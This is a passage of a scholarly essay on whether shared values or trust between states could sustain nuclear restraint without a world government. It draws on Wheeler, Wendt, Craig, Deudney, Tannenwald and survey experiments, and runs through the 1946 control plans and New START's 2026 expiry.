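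Whether a state can wisely skip inspecting another state it trusts depends on how much it would lose if that trust were mistaken. Suppose that A gains 1 from mutual restraint, that A is 99.9 per cent sure B will not cheat, and that inspectors would catch nine cheats in ten. If A would lose 2 by being cheated, inspection saves it less than 0.002 on average, which would hardly justify inspecting. If A would lose 99, inspection saves it about 0.09, nearly a tenth of its gain from mutual restraint. A state could therefore reasonably choose not to count a friend's tanks but still want inspectors in that friend's weapons laboratories.

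Some of the confidence between friendly states is well founded. Americans learn a great deal about Britain without inspecting it, because its parliament, courts and newspapers do much of their work in public and the two countries' armed forces work closely together. If Britain turned hostile, Americans would probably notice. One way to tell whether a state's confidence in another rests on knowledge or habit is to ask whether it would fall if the other state changed. Danish confidence in the United States did fall when American policy changed, so it was more than habit. But decades in which nobody asked whether Denmark could trust the United States had not settled the question permanently.

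The constructivist reply therefore explains why Germans can live calmly beside French nuclear weapons, but it doesn't answer Copeland's objection when a single mistake could be fatal. Trust may even make the problem worse, because a state that no longer checks will be slow to discover that it was wrong. India was slow to discover its mistake in 1999, after its prime minister came to trust Pakistan's leader.

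### Leaders who came to trust each other

Wheeler has studied how leaders of hostile states come to trust each other when they meet in person. It helps if each leader sees that the other may be acting out of fear, and that his own country may have caused it. If they then form a bond, they may correctly read each other's peaceful gestures, which their governments would mistake for tricks.

Reagan and Gorbachev are his most successful case. They first met in Geneva in November 1985, where each pledged not to seek military superiority. At Reykjavik the next year they came close to agreeing to abolish all nuclear weapons, but Reagan would not give up his plan for a missile defence. Gorbachev went home disappointed, but he now saw Reagan as someone he could work with, unlike the hawks in Washington, whom he still suspected of wanting superiority. Reagan later recalled "something very close to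 a friendship" between them.

Gorbachev had come to trust Reagan personally, not the United States. Wheeler and his co-authors accept that neither leader could have won over the suspicious officials in his own government without strict inspections. The trust between the two men also did not fully carry over to the next president. George H. W. Bush came away from the 1989 Malta summit with a good opinion of Gorbachev, but within months he was worrying whether Gorbachev would keep his word not to use violence against independence movements in the Baltic republics.

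The Indian case went much worse. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. That September their prime ministers, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, got on well at a private lunch in New York and began talking by telephone. In February 1999 Vajpayee rode the first bus on a reopened route from India to the Pakistani city of Lahore. Wheeler (2010), in *I Had Gone to Lahore With a Message of Goodwill*, calls this a "leap of trust". Vajpayee also visited the monument that marks the birthplace of Pakistan, to show that India accepted the country's existence. The two governments promised to warn each other of missile tests and to work to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war.

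Pakistan's army was already preparing to seize high ground near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. After Lahore, India cut back its surveillance flights near the line and played down reports of Pakistani activity. It discovered the incursion in early May, and the fighting that followed killed many soldiers and raised fears of nuclear war. Trust had led India to watch less closely and discount bad news, which might have been a strength between old friends but here helped the attackers.

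It is still unclear how far Sharif deceived Vajpayee. The army chief, Pervez Musharraf, wrote that he had briefed Sharif several times, including twice before the summit. A Pakistani intermediary said that Sharif knew nothing until late April. Sharif later claimed that Musharraf had hidden much of the plan from him. Wheeler thinks Sharif most likely approved some kind of operation without knowing how far the troops would go.

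If this is right, Vajpayee may have judged Sharif fairly well but misjudged Pakistan. Wheeler separates a leader's sincerity from his ability to keep his promises, and A needs both from B. If Vajpayee had been 99 per cent sure that Sharif was sincere but only 80 per cent sure that he could control his army, he should have been about 79 per cent sure that Pakistan would do what Sharif promised. Another meeting with Sharif could have made Vajpayee surer of his sincerity, but not of his control over the army. Musharraf had not taken part in the friendship and had no reason to feel bound by it.

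Wheeler has not explained how such trust could spread to a whole country, as two reviewers point out in Jervis, Stein and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-4*. Keren Yarhi-Milo found that his theory and evidence cover only pairs of leaders. Janice Gross Stein added that armies and bureaucracies tend to read an enemy's signals differently from political leaders and may be able to block an agreement. Wheeler accepted that the problem is unsolved and called a solution "the holy grail". His third case, Barack Obama's outreach to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, did not get far enough to test the question because the two never met.

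Ku and Mitzen (2022), in *The Dark Matter of World Politics*, suggest that personal trust between leaders depends on an assumption they do not create at the summit, that their promises bind their states. When Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty, for example, everyone took for granted that it bound both countries and not only the two men. Officials and citizens sustain this assumption by treating the state as a lasting actor whoever is in charge. A leader who conducts foreign policy as a private friendship and weakens the institutions that would carry out his promises may therefore win his counterpart's trust but give little assurance that his state will keep those promises.

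Friendship between leaders may not be necessary for a lasting peace. Stein's example is Anwar Sadat of Egypt, who flew to Jerusalem in 1977 and recognized Israel in a speech to its parliament. He and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, disliked each other intensely, but she argues that the visit convinced most of Israel's senior leaders that Sadat wanted peace. Wheeler replies that it did not convince Begin, and that the two sides needed President Jimmy Carter's mediation to reach a treaty. The treaty they signed in 1979 has outlasted both men by decades. It restricted the forces each side could keep near the border and provided for outside observers to check compliance, so neither country had to rely on the other's goodwill alone.

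## Whether shared values could last without a world government

The treaty between Egypt and Israel has kept the peace for almost half a century. A ban on nuclear weapons would have to last much longer, because people will always know how to build them. This strengthens Craig's objection that people who choose to see nuclear weapons as barbaric can later change their minds.

Even a small yearly chance of a reversal adds up over decades. Suppose the world has given up nuclear weapons because everyone finds them barbaric, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that some great power will change its mind and rearm. The chance of a reversal within 50 years is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. To keep that 50-year chance below 1 per cent, the yearly chance would have to be no more than about 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000. If each of today's nine nuclear states had an independent 1 per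 cent chance of rearming each year, at least one would almost certainly rearm within 50 years.

The yearly risk might fall over time. Wendt thinks people hold a culture more deeply the longer they practise it. If the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every ten years, the total over 50 years is about 18 per cent, and it hardly rises after that. But the risk can also jump. The five countries that left the land-mine treaty had belonged to it for more than a decade, and they left because they had become more afraid of Russia.

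A reversal would not necessarily end in disaster. A state that changed its mind would need time to rebuild its weapons, and the others might persuade or force it to stop. They might also start rebuilding their own, which would restart the arms race.

### Why Wendt thinks only a world state is stable

Wendt also concluded that shared values are not enough. His 2003 article describes five stages of world politics and argues that each of the first four will eventually break down.

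| Stage | How states treat each other | Why it does not last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | As enemies without rights | The strong conquer the weak, who later rebel, or equals wear each other out and agree to coexist |
| Society of states | As rivals who may still fight limited wars | Better weapons make even limited wars very costly, and citizens do not want to die in them |
| World society | As neighbours who settle disputes peacefully | A revolution may produce an aggressor, and nobody has a duty to help its victims |
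| Collective security | As friends who defend one another | Any state can still leave, rearm and attack |
| World state | As parts of one body whose common authority can compel them | Wendt expects no further stage |

Constructivists who hope to do without a world government want the world to stop at the third or fourth stage. Wendt thinks the world could skip stages or slip back, but could not stay at either of those two stages for good. He argues that even if Germany and its allies had won the Second World War, the peoples they conquered would eventually have broken up the new empire or won full recognition within it.

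Wendt argues that states have to develop a common identity before they can found a world state, because fear of war is not enough to unite them. States that can retaliate with nuclear weapons may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as both superpowers did in the Cold War. Even if states formed a common army, its members would be armed and could threaten one another, with no higher power to protect them.

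Wendt offers a selfish reason for moving from the third stage to the fourth. Suppose states A and B no longer fear each other, and a hostile state, C, threatens only B. If C conquers B, A's peaceful border with B becomes a dangerous border with C, so A has a reason to help. This argument works well for neighbours, but Chile would gain very little safety of this kind by defending Latvia.

Wendt thinks the fourth stage fails because its members are still sovereign. The other members have no right to stop one from leaving and arming itself, and even a loyal member can later decide that another people no longer matters. He considers "unauthorized violence by rogue Great Powers" the key problem for any order short of a world state.

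It is less clear why states at this stage would go on to form a world state instead of returning to rivalry. Wendt expects them to remember how bad things used to be. He also thinks states that already defend each other could hardly object to making that duty binding, since their only reason to refuse would be to keep the option of changing their minds. But France, for example, could sincerely intend to defend Poland and still refuse because it fears that other members will change or that a hostile group will capture the common authority.

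Wendt's main reason is that recognition is not secure while it depends on someone else's goodwill, so weaker states will keep demanding a right that they can enforce. He admits that great powers have much less to gain, but he expects them to give in eventually because small states and armed groups will acquire more destructive weapons, and because smaller states may join to form new great powers. This route to a world state is alarming because it involves the very dangers that a world state should remove. Wendt even suggests that the memory of a regional nuclear war could help unite the world. Craig insists that states must reach agreement before a general nuclear war, because the few survivors would see the case for world government too late.

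A world state might not last either. Wendt claims only that nothing inside the system would necessarily bring it down, and accepts that an outside shock could. A world state could use force to prevent secession, but he concedes that force has failed to hold some existing states together. The Soviet Union lasted less than seventy years, and its collapse left nuclear weapons in four of the new countries. If a world state had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would be no more likely to survive 50 years than the shared values in the earlier example. But it would have the authority to act at the first sign of a secret weapons programme, before one state's change of mind led the others to rearm.

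### Does "inevitable" leave people any choice?

Wendt's explanation is teleological, which means it explains a process by the end it moves towards. He compares the world to a puppy, which becomes a dog without trying to unless it falls ill or dies first. Shannon objects that the theory neglects human agency while also relying on it, since the stages advance only if people demand recognition, refuse to fight and build institutions. He adds that presenting a world state as certain distracts attention from the conditions that could make one possible.

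Wendt had already argued that people still choose the path and the speed. In his reply to Shannon, he adds that teleological thinking makes people aware of how their everyday actions contribute to the eventual outcome. It also gives them hope and encourages them to believe that groups, like individuals, can decide their own fate. These are reasons to want the theory to be true, but they are not evidence for it. Wendt also warns that people who believe in an inevitable future may use force to hasten it, citing Nazism and Bolshevism as examples.

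The comparison with a puppy also has a weakness, because we have watched many puppies become dogs but have seen only part of one world's history. Wendt's most striking evidence is an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 now. Much of that consolidation came through conquest, which is far more dangerous against a state with nuclear weapons. The number of states also rose in the twentieth century as empires broke up.

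Wendt allows for such reversals by saying that two steps forward will eventually follow any step back. This makes the theory very hard to refute, because any setback can be treated as temporary. The theory also assumes that humanity survives its setbacks. Shannon's focus on conditions is more useful for anyone deciding what to do about a dangerous technology, because even if only a world state would be stable, one may never form.

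### Which has to come first?

Many mid-twentieth-century realists took world government more seriously than most realists do now. *The (classical) Realist vision of global reform* (Scheuerman, 2010) finds that Reinhold Niebuhr, Hans Morgenthau and others considered a world state a desirable long-term goal. But they thought reformers also had to build what they called a supranational society, the deep social ties that any government above the nation would need.

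During the Second World War, Niebuhr (1942) criticized both the idealists who wanted a single world government and the realists who doubted that one was possible. Two years later, in *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness*, he called the world community "mankind's final possibility and impossibility". The thermonuclear bomb made the problem more urgent. According to Craig's *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), Niebuhr and Morgenthau both decided around 1960 that a world state had become logically necessary.

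Morgenthau did not think the superpowers could simply found a world government. He argued that their arms race reflected a competition for power, so they had to settle the political contest before they could disarm. According to Craig, the only quicker ways were for the United States to disarm alone and concede the contest to the Soviet Union, or for the West to conquer the Soviet Union. Morgenthau found both unacceptable, so the only option left was to muddle through.

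Shared values would have to last only until a world state could protect them. This could resolve the apparent circularity between the two claims, that shared values cannot last without a world state and that a world state cannot work without them. If a worldwide "we" had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 74 per cent chance of surviving for 30 years, which might be long enough to found a world state. In Wendt's stages, too, states form a common identity before they give up their sovereignty.

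States would probably keep their most dangerous weapons during those 30 years, because they would not yet have a common authority to protect them. Even if shared values made a world state possible, they might not be enough to make any state disarm before it existed.

States could also gradually build the society and the government together, as France and Germany began to do with coal and steel. In Scheuerman's reading, the classical realists also wanted society and institutions to develop side by side.

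Speer, a critic of Morgenthau, thought this gradual approach did not match the problem. In a passage quoted in *Echoes of a Forgotten Past*, he complained that Morgenthau began with a world even worse than Hobbes's, in which states lust for power, and then proposed a gradual solution in the spirit of Locke. It is hard to see how moral and political bonds could start to grow between states that hostile, so if they can grow, Morgenthau's original description was probably too bleak.

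The European example suggests that both descriptions can be right about different things. States may be willing to share rules about steel even if they would never share an army. But after seven decades of common institutions, France still controls its nuclear weapons alone. States would also find it hard to hand over control of force gradually, because a state that has given up nine-tenths of its warheads can still destroy several cities. Gradual construction therefore breaks the circle for trade and law, but nobody has yet shown that it does so for nuclear weapons.

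Many states formed before their people shared a national identity, then helped create one. Italy existed for decades before most of its people spoke Italian, and French schools taught the national language to children who spoke Breton or Occitan at home. But Italy's unification and much of France's territorial expansion depended on war, and no one could safely unite today's nuclear powers that way.

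### Restraint without a ruler

Deudney hopes to avoid the circle by doing without a world state. He agrees with Wendt that weapons have become too destructive for any state to protect its people. States had to become larger as weapons became more destructive, but since the invention of the thermonuclear missile, even a country the size of a continent is too small to provide that protection.

He proposes restraining the weapons instead of handing them to a ruler. As Jebari and Adler describe the plan, states would demobilize the means of destruction, separate them, and slow down their use. For example, they might store warheads far from missiles. Using a weapon would require the consent of several separate authorities. If the system worked, even the strongest states would come to depend on it for their security.

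Craig's objection that Russia and China would see such an order as American rule draws partly on a 2012 paper by Deudney and John Ikenberry. They urged the United States to use its power to promote democracy and work for the worldwide triumph of liberalism. Craig argued that only America had the power to lead such an effort, and that other states would care more about who ran the new institutions than about how their founders described them. Stalin had understood this when he rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Washington would not disarm either if Russian and Chinese officials dominated the system.

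If Russia and China stayed out, the members would need to keep their own nuclear weapons under central command, and the world would look much as it does now. Craig sees two ways to bring in the outsiders. The West could wait for them to become liberal, which may never happen, or the United States could seek enough nuclear superiority to force them to join, which could start the war everyone wants to avoid.

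The fear of foreign rule is a much stronger objection to spreading democracy than to binding controls on weapons. The Soviet Union accepted weapons inspections in 1987 without becoming liberal or submitting to American rule. If Beijing, Moscow and Washington each had to consent before anyone could use a weapon, none of them would rule the others. However, a state that could veto the use of force could also block action against its own cheating. Removing the veto would solve this problem but bring back the fear of foreign rule.

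Craig's own solution faces a similar difficulty. He wants the nuclear powers to compromise and create a world state that none of them dominates, because only a state with a full monopoly of nuclear weapons could assure each of them that the others had disarmed. A stronger world state would offer a better guarantee against cheating, but it would also give more power to anyone who captured it.

### Whose values, and what happens to dissenters?

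A lasting order might also be a bad one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant and Waltz, like Deudney, feared a world tyranny, and Waltz added that resistance to such a tyranny might lead to endless civil wars.

Wendt replies that a despotic world state would be unstable, because the people it refused to recognize as equals would keep struggling. But he also says that unequal political orders have survived for long periods, so that instability may be little comfort to the people living under such a state. His better reply is that sovereign states already use violence against foreigners without answering to them. He asks to whom the United States is accountable for the thousands of civilians it killed in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. A world state could give foreigners harmed by such violence a court to appeal to, but only an independent court would help them.

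A world united by shared values alone could be repressive even without a central police force. If everyone's safety depended on no great power ever changing its mind, people who questioned the common values would look dangerous. To keep the chance of a reversal near one in 5,000 each year, governments might try to control what schools taught, what newspapers printed and which parties could stand for election. John Stuart Mill warned in *On Liberty* (1859) that society can oppress people even more thoroughly than the law does. A world state with excellent inspectors could let people praise nuclear weapons and forbid only building them.

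Much depends on how many values everyone has to share. A narrow agreement never to build a certain weapon would leave dissenters free to disagree about most other things, but it would not by itself make states see one another as "we" or trust each other without inspections. A broader agreement might produce that trust, but it would also make Walzer's objection that some ways of life need a degree of separation much stronger. The most powerful states would also have the most influence over which values became universal.

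Secession would test any of these orders. Wendt thinks a world state would have to welcome national differences, and he sees the independence of former colonies as progress because peoples can join a larger union freely only once others recognize them. But even a world state that left much to local control could not let a region leave with an army, and it would treat people who took up arms to secede as criminals, whatever their grievance.

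### How long it might take

Jebari and Adler argue that the world will probably develop some system of governance if humanity survives long enough. They define governance broadly, as institutions that greatly reduce the risk of war, settle disputes with accepted authority and help states cooperate. Their definition covers Wendt's world state, Deudney's system of restraints and a worldwide union like the European Union. They find arguments for this outcome in realism, liberalism and constructivism.

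This agreement is weakened by people within each school who reject the conclusion. The realist John Mearsheimer believes that oceans prevent any state from dominating the world, and that strong states use institutions to serve their own interests. Jebari and Adler reply that modern forces can reach much farther than the British Empire's could. That answers his point about oceans, but they leave his point about institutions to liberal theorists.

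A stronger argument is that such a system would reduce the risk of human extinction by making war between great powers less likely and limiting the dangers that rivalry creates in peacetime. The Soviet Union, for example, built a biological weapons programme that could produce up to 90 tons of smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax. States that trusted each other could also work together on projects that are risky in a divided world. Carl Sagan argued that a system for deflecting asteroids would increase the danger unless global institutions could build trust.

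The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that political unity would help enough. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so a government responsible for everyone would have only about twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as the US government. Jebari and Adler answer that a world system would help mainly by removing the rivalry that leads states to risk extinction. They are probably right, but they consider only extinction, so a world system that prevented it would count as a success even if it became a permanent tyranny.

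Wendt guesses that a world state will emerge in 100 to 200 years, though he puts a question mark after the figure and says that his argument doesn't depend on it. Jebari and Adler also expect that a world system, if one emerges at all, will do so within a few centuries. They point to new institutions such as the International Criminal Court, and to the growth of world trade from about 25 per cent of global output in 1972 to about 63 per cent in 2022.

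Neither trend is much evidence about control over weapons. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the court. Trade has grown little relative to the world economy since 2008, when it was already about 60 per cent of output, and the great powers have become more hostile. An essay published alongside *The Institutional Dynamics of Global Governance in Hard Times* (2025) argues that global governance has declined because of the changing distribution of power among states.

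A delay of a century or two could be very dangerous. Jebari and Adler cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance that humanity will die out or suffer an irreversible collapse this century. If the risk stayed the same each century, the total would be about 31 per cent over 200 years and 60 per cent over 500. Any race for superintelligence between the United States and China would probably be over long before a world state formed, so both governments will have to decide how to handle it without one.

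## What shared norms have and have not done about nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of what shared norms can do about a dangerous technology without a world government. No state has used one in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, even though nuclear powers have fought, and sometimes lost, wars against countries that had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this restraint to a norm she calls the nuclear taboo, a shared belief that it is wrong to use these weapons first, even when they would bring a military advantage.

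### The evidence for a taboo

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Tannenwald examined what American leaders said and wrote during four wars in which they could have used nuclear weapons. There was no taboo in 1945, but one was forming by the Korean War. President Truman had told his advisers in 1948 that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it kills women and children, and he did not use it when Chinese troops drove his army back in late 1950. The next administration wanted to treat nuclear weapons like any other munition, and its secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said in 1953 that the government somehow had to remove the taboo. This is good evidence for Tannenwald's argument, since Dulles disliked the norm and still treated it as an obstacle.

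About 58,000 American soldiers died in Vietnam, and the United States lost the war. When North Vietnamese troops surrounded an American base at Khe Sanh in 1968, the American commander's staff began studying nuclear options, and Washington ordered them to stop. In 1972 President Nixon told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, that he would rather use the nuclear bomb, and Kissinger replied that this would be too much. Before the Gulf War of 1991, General Colin Powell had his staff work out how many small nuclear weapons it would take to damage one Iraqi division. They found that it would take a considerable number, and Powell had the study destroyed.

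In Tannenwald's account, leaders who once weighed the drawbacks of using the bomb came to see its use as something a civilized country does not do. Countries without nuclear weapons seem to have noticed that nuclear powers were reluctant to use them. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973 although Israel probably had the bomb, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, a nuclear power, in 1982.

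Constructivists also point out how few states have built the bomb. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have it in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. South Africa built six weapons and dismantled them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states could keep their nuclear weapons for the time being but had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and the other members promised never to build any. Maria Rost Rublee has argued that the treaty changed the bomb from a sign of modernity and rank into a sign that a government had broken its word.

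Realists can explain many of the same cases without appealing to norms. The United States protected South Korea and Taiwan, and in the 1970s and 1980s it pressed both to end their weapons programmes. Most other countries had no enemy that would have justified the expense of building nuclear weapons. Norms probably made it easier for governments to forgo them, but a government that relies on an American security guarantee may reconsider if it doubts the guarantee.

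### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil had no nuclear protector in this sense, so they are a better case for the constructivists. They were rivals for influence in South America, and by the late 1970s both had military governments. Each was working on plants that could have supplied material for a bomb. Neither would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered unfair to countries without nuclear weapons.

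The rivalry between Argentina and Brazil eased in 1979, when they settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná River. They agreed to cooperate on nuclear research the following year. In 1983, before announcing to the world that it had learned to enrich uranium, Argentina told Brazil's president. Brazil did the same for Argentina in 1987. The two presidents then visited enrichment plants in each other's countries. In 1990 Brazil's president publicly closed a deep shaft that the armed forces had dug, apparently for a nuclear test. A year later the two countries founded a joint agency that sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also sends inspectors. Argentina joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995, and Brazil joined in 1998.

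This is close to the sequence constructivists hope for. Contact came first, then reassurance, and each government stopped describing the other as a threat. Shared democratic values cannot have started the process, because it began under military rule, though elected presidents took it much further. American pressure and heavy foreign debts gave both countries other reasons to give up expensive secret programmes.

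The case of Argentina and Brazil was easier than disarmament because neither country had a bomb to give up and they had not fought each other since the nineteenth century. In Adler and Barnett's model, states that come to trust each other begin to dismantle their inspection arrangements, but Argentina and Brazil have kept theirs for 35 years and remained friends.

### Would the public approve?

If the taboo were as strong as the word suggests, most people would reject a nuclear strike even when it would work better than the alternatives. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). Americans read an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria. The United States could destroy the site with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either would kill about 1,000 Syrian civilians. The researchers varied each option's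 chance of success.

When the nuclear and conventional attacks each had a 90 per cent chance of success, about 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional attack had only a 45 per cent chance, just over half did. People who opposed the nuclear option mostly worried about setting a precedent that might lead others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Press and his colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons.

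Sagan and Valentino raised the number of deaths in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In their story, Iran had attacked an American warship and the United States had invaded. The president could order the army on to Tehran, at a cost of about 20,000 American lives, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. The survey, which they ran in 2015, gave these results:

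| Attack on Mashhad | Iranian civilians killed | Share who preferred it to a ground war |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 48% |
| Conventional bombing | 100,000 | about 67% |

Close to 60 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered the nuclear strike, even if it killed 2 million people.

The results show some aversion to nuclear weapons themselves. When the number of deaths was the same, support for the attack was about 11 points lower if the weapon was nuclear, and in the Syrian story four in five people chose the conventional missiles when both would work equally well. A taboo is supposed to rule an act out, but for many respondents this aversion disappeared once the nuclear weapon offered enough of an advantage.

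Later studies are more mixed. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) ran experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and found substantial support in each country for nuclear strikes that would be more effective than conventional ones. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco surveyed Russians in 2021 about an imagined war with NATO in the Baltic region, and found that most disapproved of a nuclear strike. Answers also depend on how the survey is worded. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020) repeated the Iranian experiment and found less support for the attack when the survey prompted people to consider the ethics and law of killing civilians. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells (2021) also found less support when they described the effects of the bomb more vividly. A president deciding on a nuclear strike would hear from lawyers, generals and foreign leaders, so the respondents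 with more information may be the better guide to that decision.

Tannenwald replies that the taboo consists of what leaders, officials and armed forces expect of one another, which private answers to a hypothetical question do not measure. She also thinks that a taboo can exist even when people are tempted to break it. Records of war games that American officials played during the Cold War give her some support on leaders. Reid Pauly (2018) found that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even in serious crises. However, in Tannenwald's own history, public opinion was important in creating the taboo, because leaders feared what voters would think. If most voters would approve of a strike after the president ordered it, leaders have one less reason to hold back.

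### Prudence and deterrence as explanations

Leaders may also have held back from using nuclear weapons because they feared retaliation or saw little use for them. These motives are hard to separate from the taboo in the post-1945 wars that Tannenwald studied.

| War | Could the enemy's allies have retaliated with nuclear weapons? | Would nuclear weapons have helped the United States? |
|---|---|---|
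| Korea, 1950–53 | The Soviet Union had a small arsenal | Possibly, since the war ended in stalemate |
| Vietnam, 1965–73 | The Soviet Union and China both could | Scientists who studied this for the Pentagon doubted it |
| Gulf War, 1991 | It was very unlikely that anyone would | They were not needed, since conventional forces won in six weeks |

Fear of retaliation explains American nuclear restraint less well in the Gulf War than in other wars, but that is also the war in which the United States could most easily do without nuclear weapons. There has been no clean test, which would need a leader who was losing badly, could win with a nuclear strike and had no reason to fear retaliation.

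In the autumn of 2022, Russian troops were retreating in Ukraine, a country without nuclear weapons. President Putin was making nuclear threats, and American officials seriously feared that he would carry them out, but he did not. China and India publicly opposed nuclear use, as the taboo against it would lead us to expect. Putin's restraint may also have had other causes, since the United States warned of catastrophic consequences and a few nuclear strikes on scattered troops might not have won the war.

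The political scientist T. V. Paul prefers the term "tradition of non-use." He thinks leaders worry mainly about their country's reputation and the precedent they would set. His view is closer to Tannenwald's than it seems, because a strike would hurt a country's reputation only if others thought it wrong. A leader may hold back out of self-interest because many other people believe in the norm. In Wendt's terms, such a leader has internalized the norm to the second degree but not the third, and might ignore it if defeat seemed worse than the damage to the country's reputation.

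A war between great powers would put leaders in that position. Lewis-Jones cites a series of war games about a Chinese attack on Taiwan, in which 3 of 15 rounds ended in a large nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. He also cites Adam Biggs, who inferred from two historical cases that a nuclear attack is more likely at the end of a great-power war than at the beginning. The taboo has probably helped to prevent nuclear use in smaller wars, but nobody knows whether it would do so in a great-power war.

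### The plans of 1946

States can follow a norm against using nuclear weapons and still keep them. The most serious attempt to put the weapons under international control came when only the United States had any.

The physicist Niels Bohr had been urging international control since 1944. In late 1945 Truman agreed to commission a plan from the State Department. Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, oversaw the work. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which the government published in March 1946, argued that inspection alone would not be enough, because a country with its own uranium plants could use them to make bombs whenever it chose. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. National governments could still do harmless work, such as using radioactive materials in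 medicine. The authority would spread its plants among many countries. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would know at once that it wanted a bomb and would have plants of their own with which to respond.

The United States would have handed over its knowledge and materials in stages and kept its bombs until late in the process. Meanwhile, Craig explains, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own atomic work and admit inspectors, many of them from the West. It would then have had to trust a Western-dominated body to take over the American weapons.

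Truman's advisers thought the plan too risky for the United States as well. In February 1946 a radio broadcast revealed that Soviet spies had penetrated the atomic project. American officials now had to consider that the Soviet Union might secretly build a bomb from stolen designs after the United States had given up its own. Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present a revised plan to the United Nations, which he did in June. Under Baruch's version, the United States would give up nothing until a complete inspection system was in place. The Security Council would punish any country it caught with a secret project, and no member could veto the punishment.

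The Soviet Union already had such a project, and both governments knew it. Craig argues that if Stalin had accepted the plan, he would have invited an attack on his country that he had no power to block. The Soviet Union proposed instead that states first ban and destroy all atomic weapons, which only the United States then had, and work out inspections afterwards. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further without Soviet agreement.

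During these debates, the American military chiefs thought even a "99% guarantee" was not good enough. The world's only atomic weapons at the time were a few crude American bombs.

Craig concludes that neither country would have disarmed under anything less than a world government with real authority. Both rejected a weaker body, which supports the claim that a weaker body would not have been enough. But nobody offered them a world government, so the episode does not show whether they would have accepted one. Stalin's objection to Western control would have applied even more strongly to a world state with Western officials and an army.

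### Did leaders see the wrong threat?

Some constructivists think the plans failed because of what leaders believed the bomb threatened. Buzan and Wæver call it macrosecuritization when leaders treat something as a threat to the survival of a group larger than a nation, such as humanity. Nathan Sears used this idea to explain why states have so often failed to act on dangers to humanity. Scientists like Bohr said the bomb endangered everyone. Truman half believed them but was also responsible for US security. Stalin seems never to have taken the idea seriously. Each treated his own bomb as protection against the other's.

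Sears's explanation fits the record of 1946, but it doesn't really compete with fear of cheating as an explanation. A president who cared equally about all human beings could still have refused the plan if he thought the worst outcome for humanity was Stalin having the world's only atomic bombs. To reach agreement, both leaders would have had to believe that the bomb threatened everyone, and each would have had to know that the other believed it.

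Leaders later came to see nuclear war as a threat to civilization but kept the weapons. Matthew Rendall, in *Macrosecuritisation Failure and Technological Lock-in* (2025), argues that they recognized the danger too late. People disagreed about it when the technology was new and fairly easy to stop. By the time they agreed, armed forces, alliances and strategies depended on the technology.

Rendall adds that each generation is tempted to rely on deterrence. It probably makes major wars less frequent, but if it fails, the war will be far worse. If deterrence had a 0.5 per cent chance of failing each year, a president who served for eight years would face a risk of about 4 per cent, and could reasonably hope to leave office before it failed. Over 200 years the risk would be about 63 per cent, but most of the people who would bear it have not been born. Surveys since the Cold War have found that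 many Americans and Russians think a nuclear war could well kill them, yet few name it among their country's main problems. They see it as a distant danger they can do nothing about.

Lewis-Jones thinks the obstacle is partly the identity that constructivists hope to change. States want a stable sense of who they are, and some have made nuclear weapons part of it. NATO describes itself as a nuclear alliance, and governments that have relied on deterrence for decades would find it unsettling to stop, even if stopping made them safer. In his view, states will protect humanity from nuclear war only if they come to see doing so as part of their own national security. This asks less of them than a worldwide "we" would, since each government could still put its own people first.

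His argument also suggests that shared ideas can keep nuclear weapons in place. Members of a friendly alliance may all be so convinced the weapons protect them that none asks whether the alliance should rely on them.

### Treaties and arsenals in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It was already weak because inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep respecting the limits while they negotiated a new agreement. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, wanted a new kind of arms control that included China.

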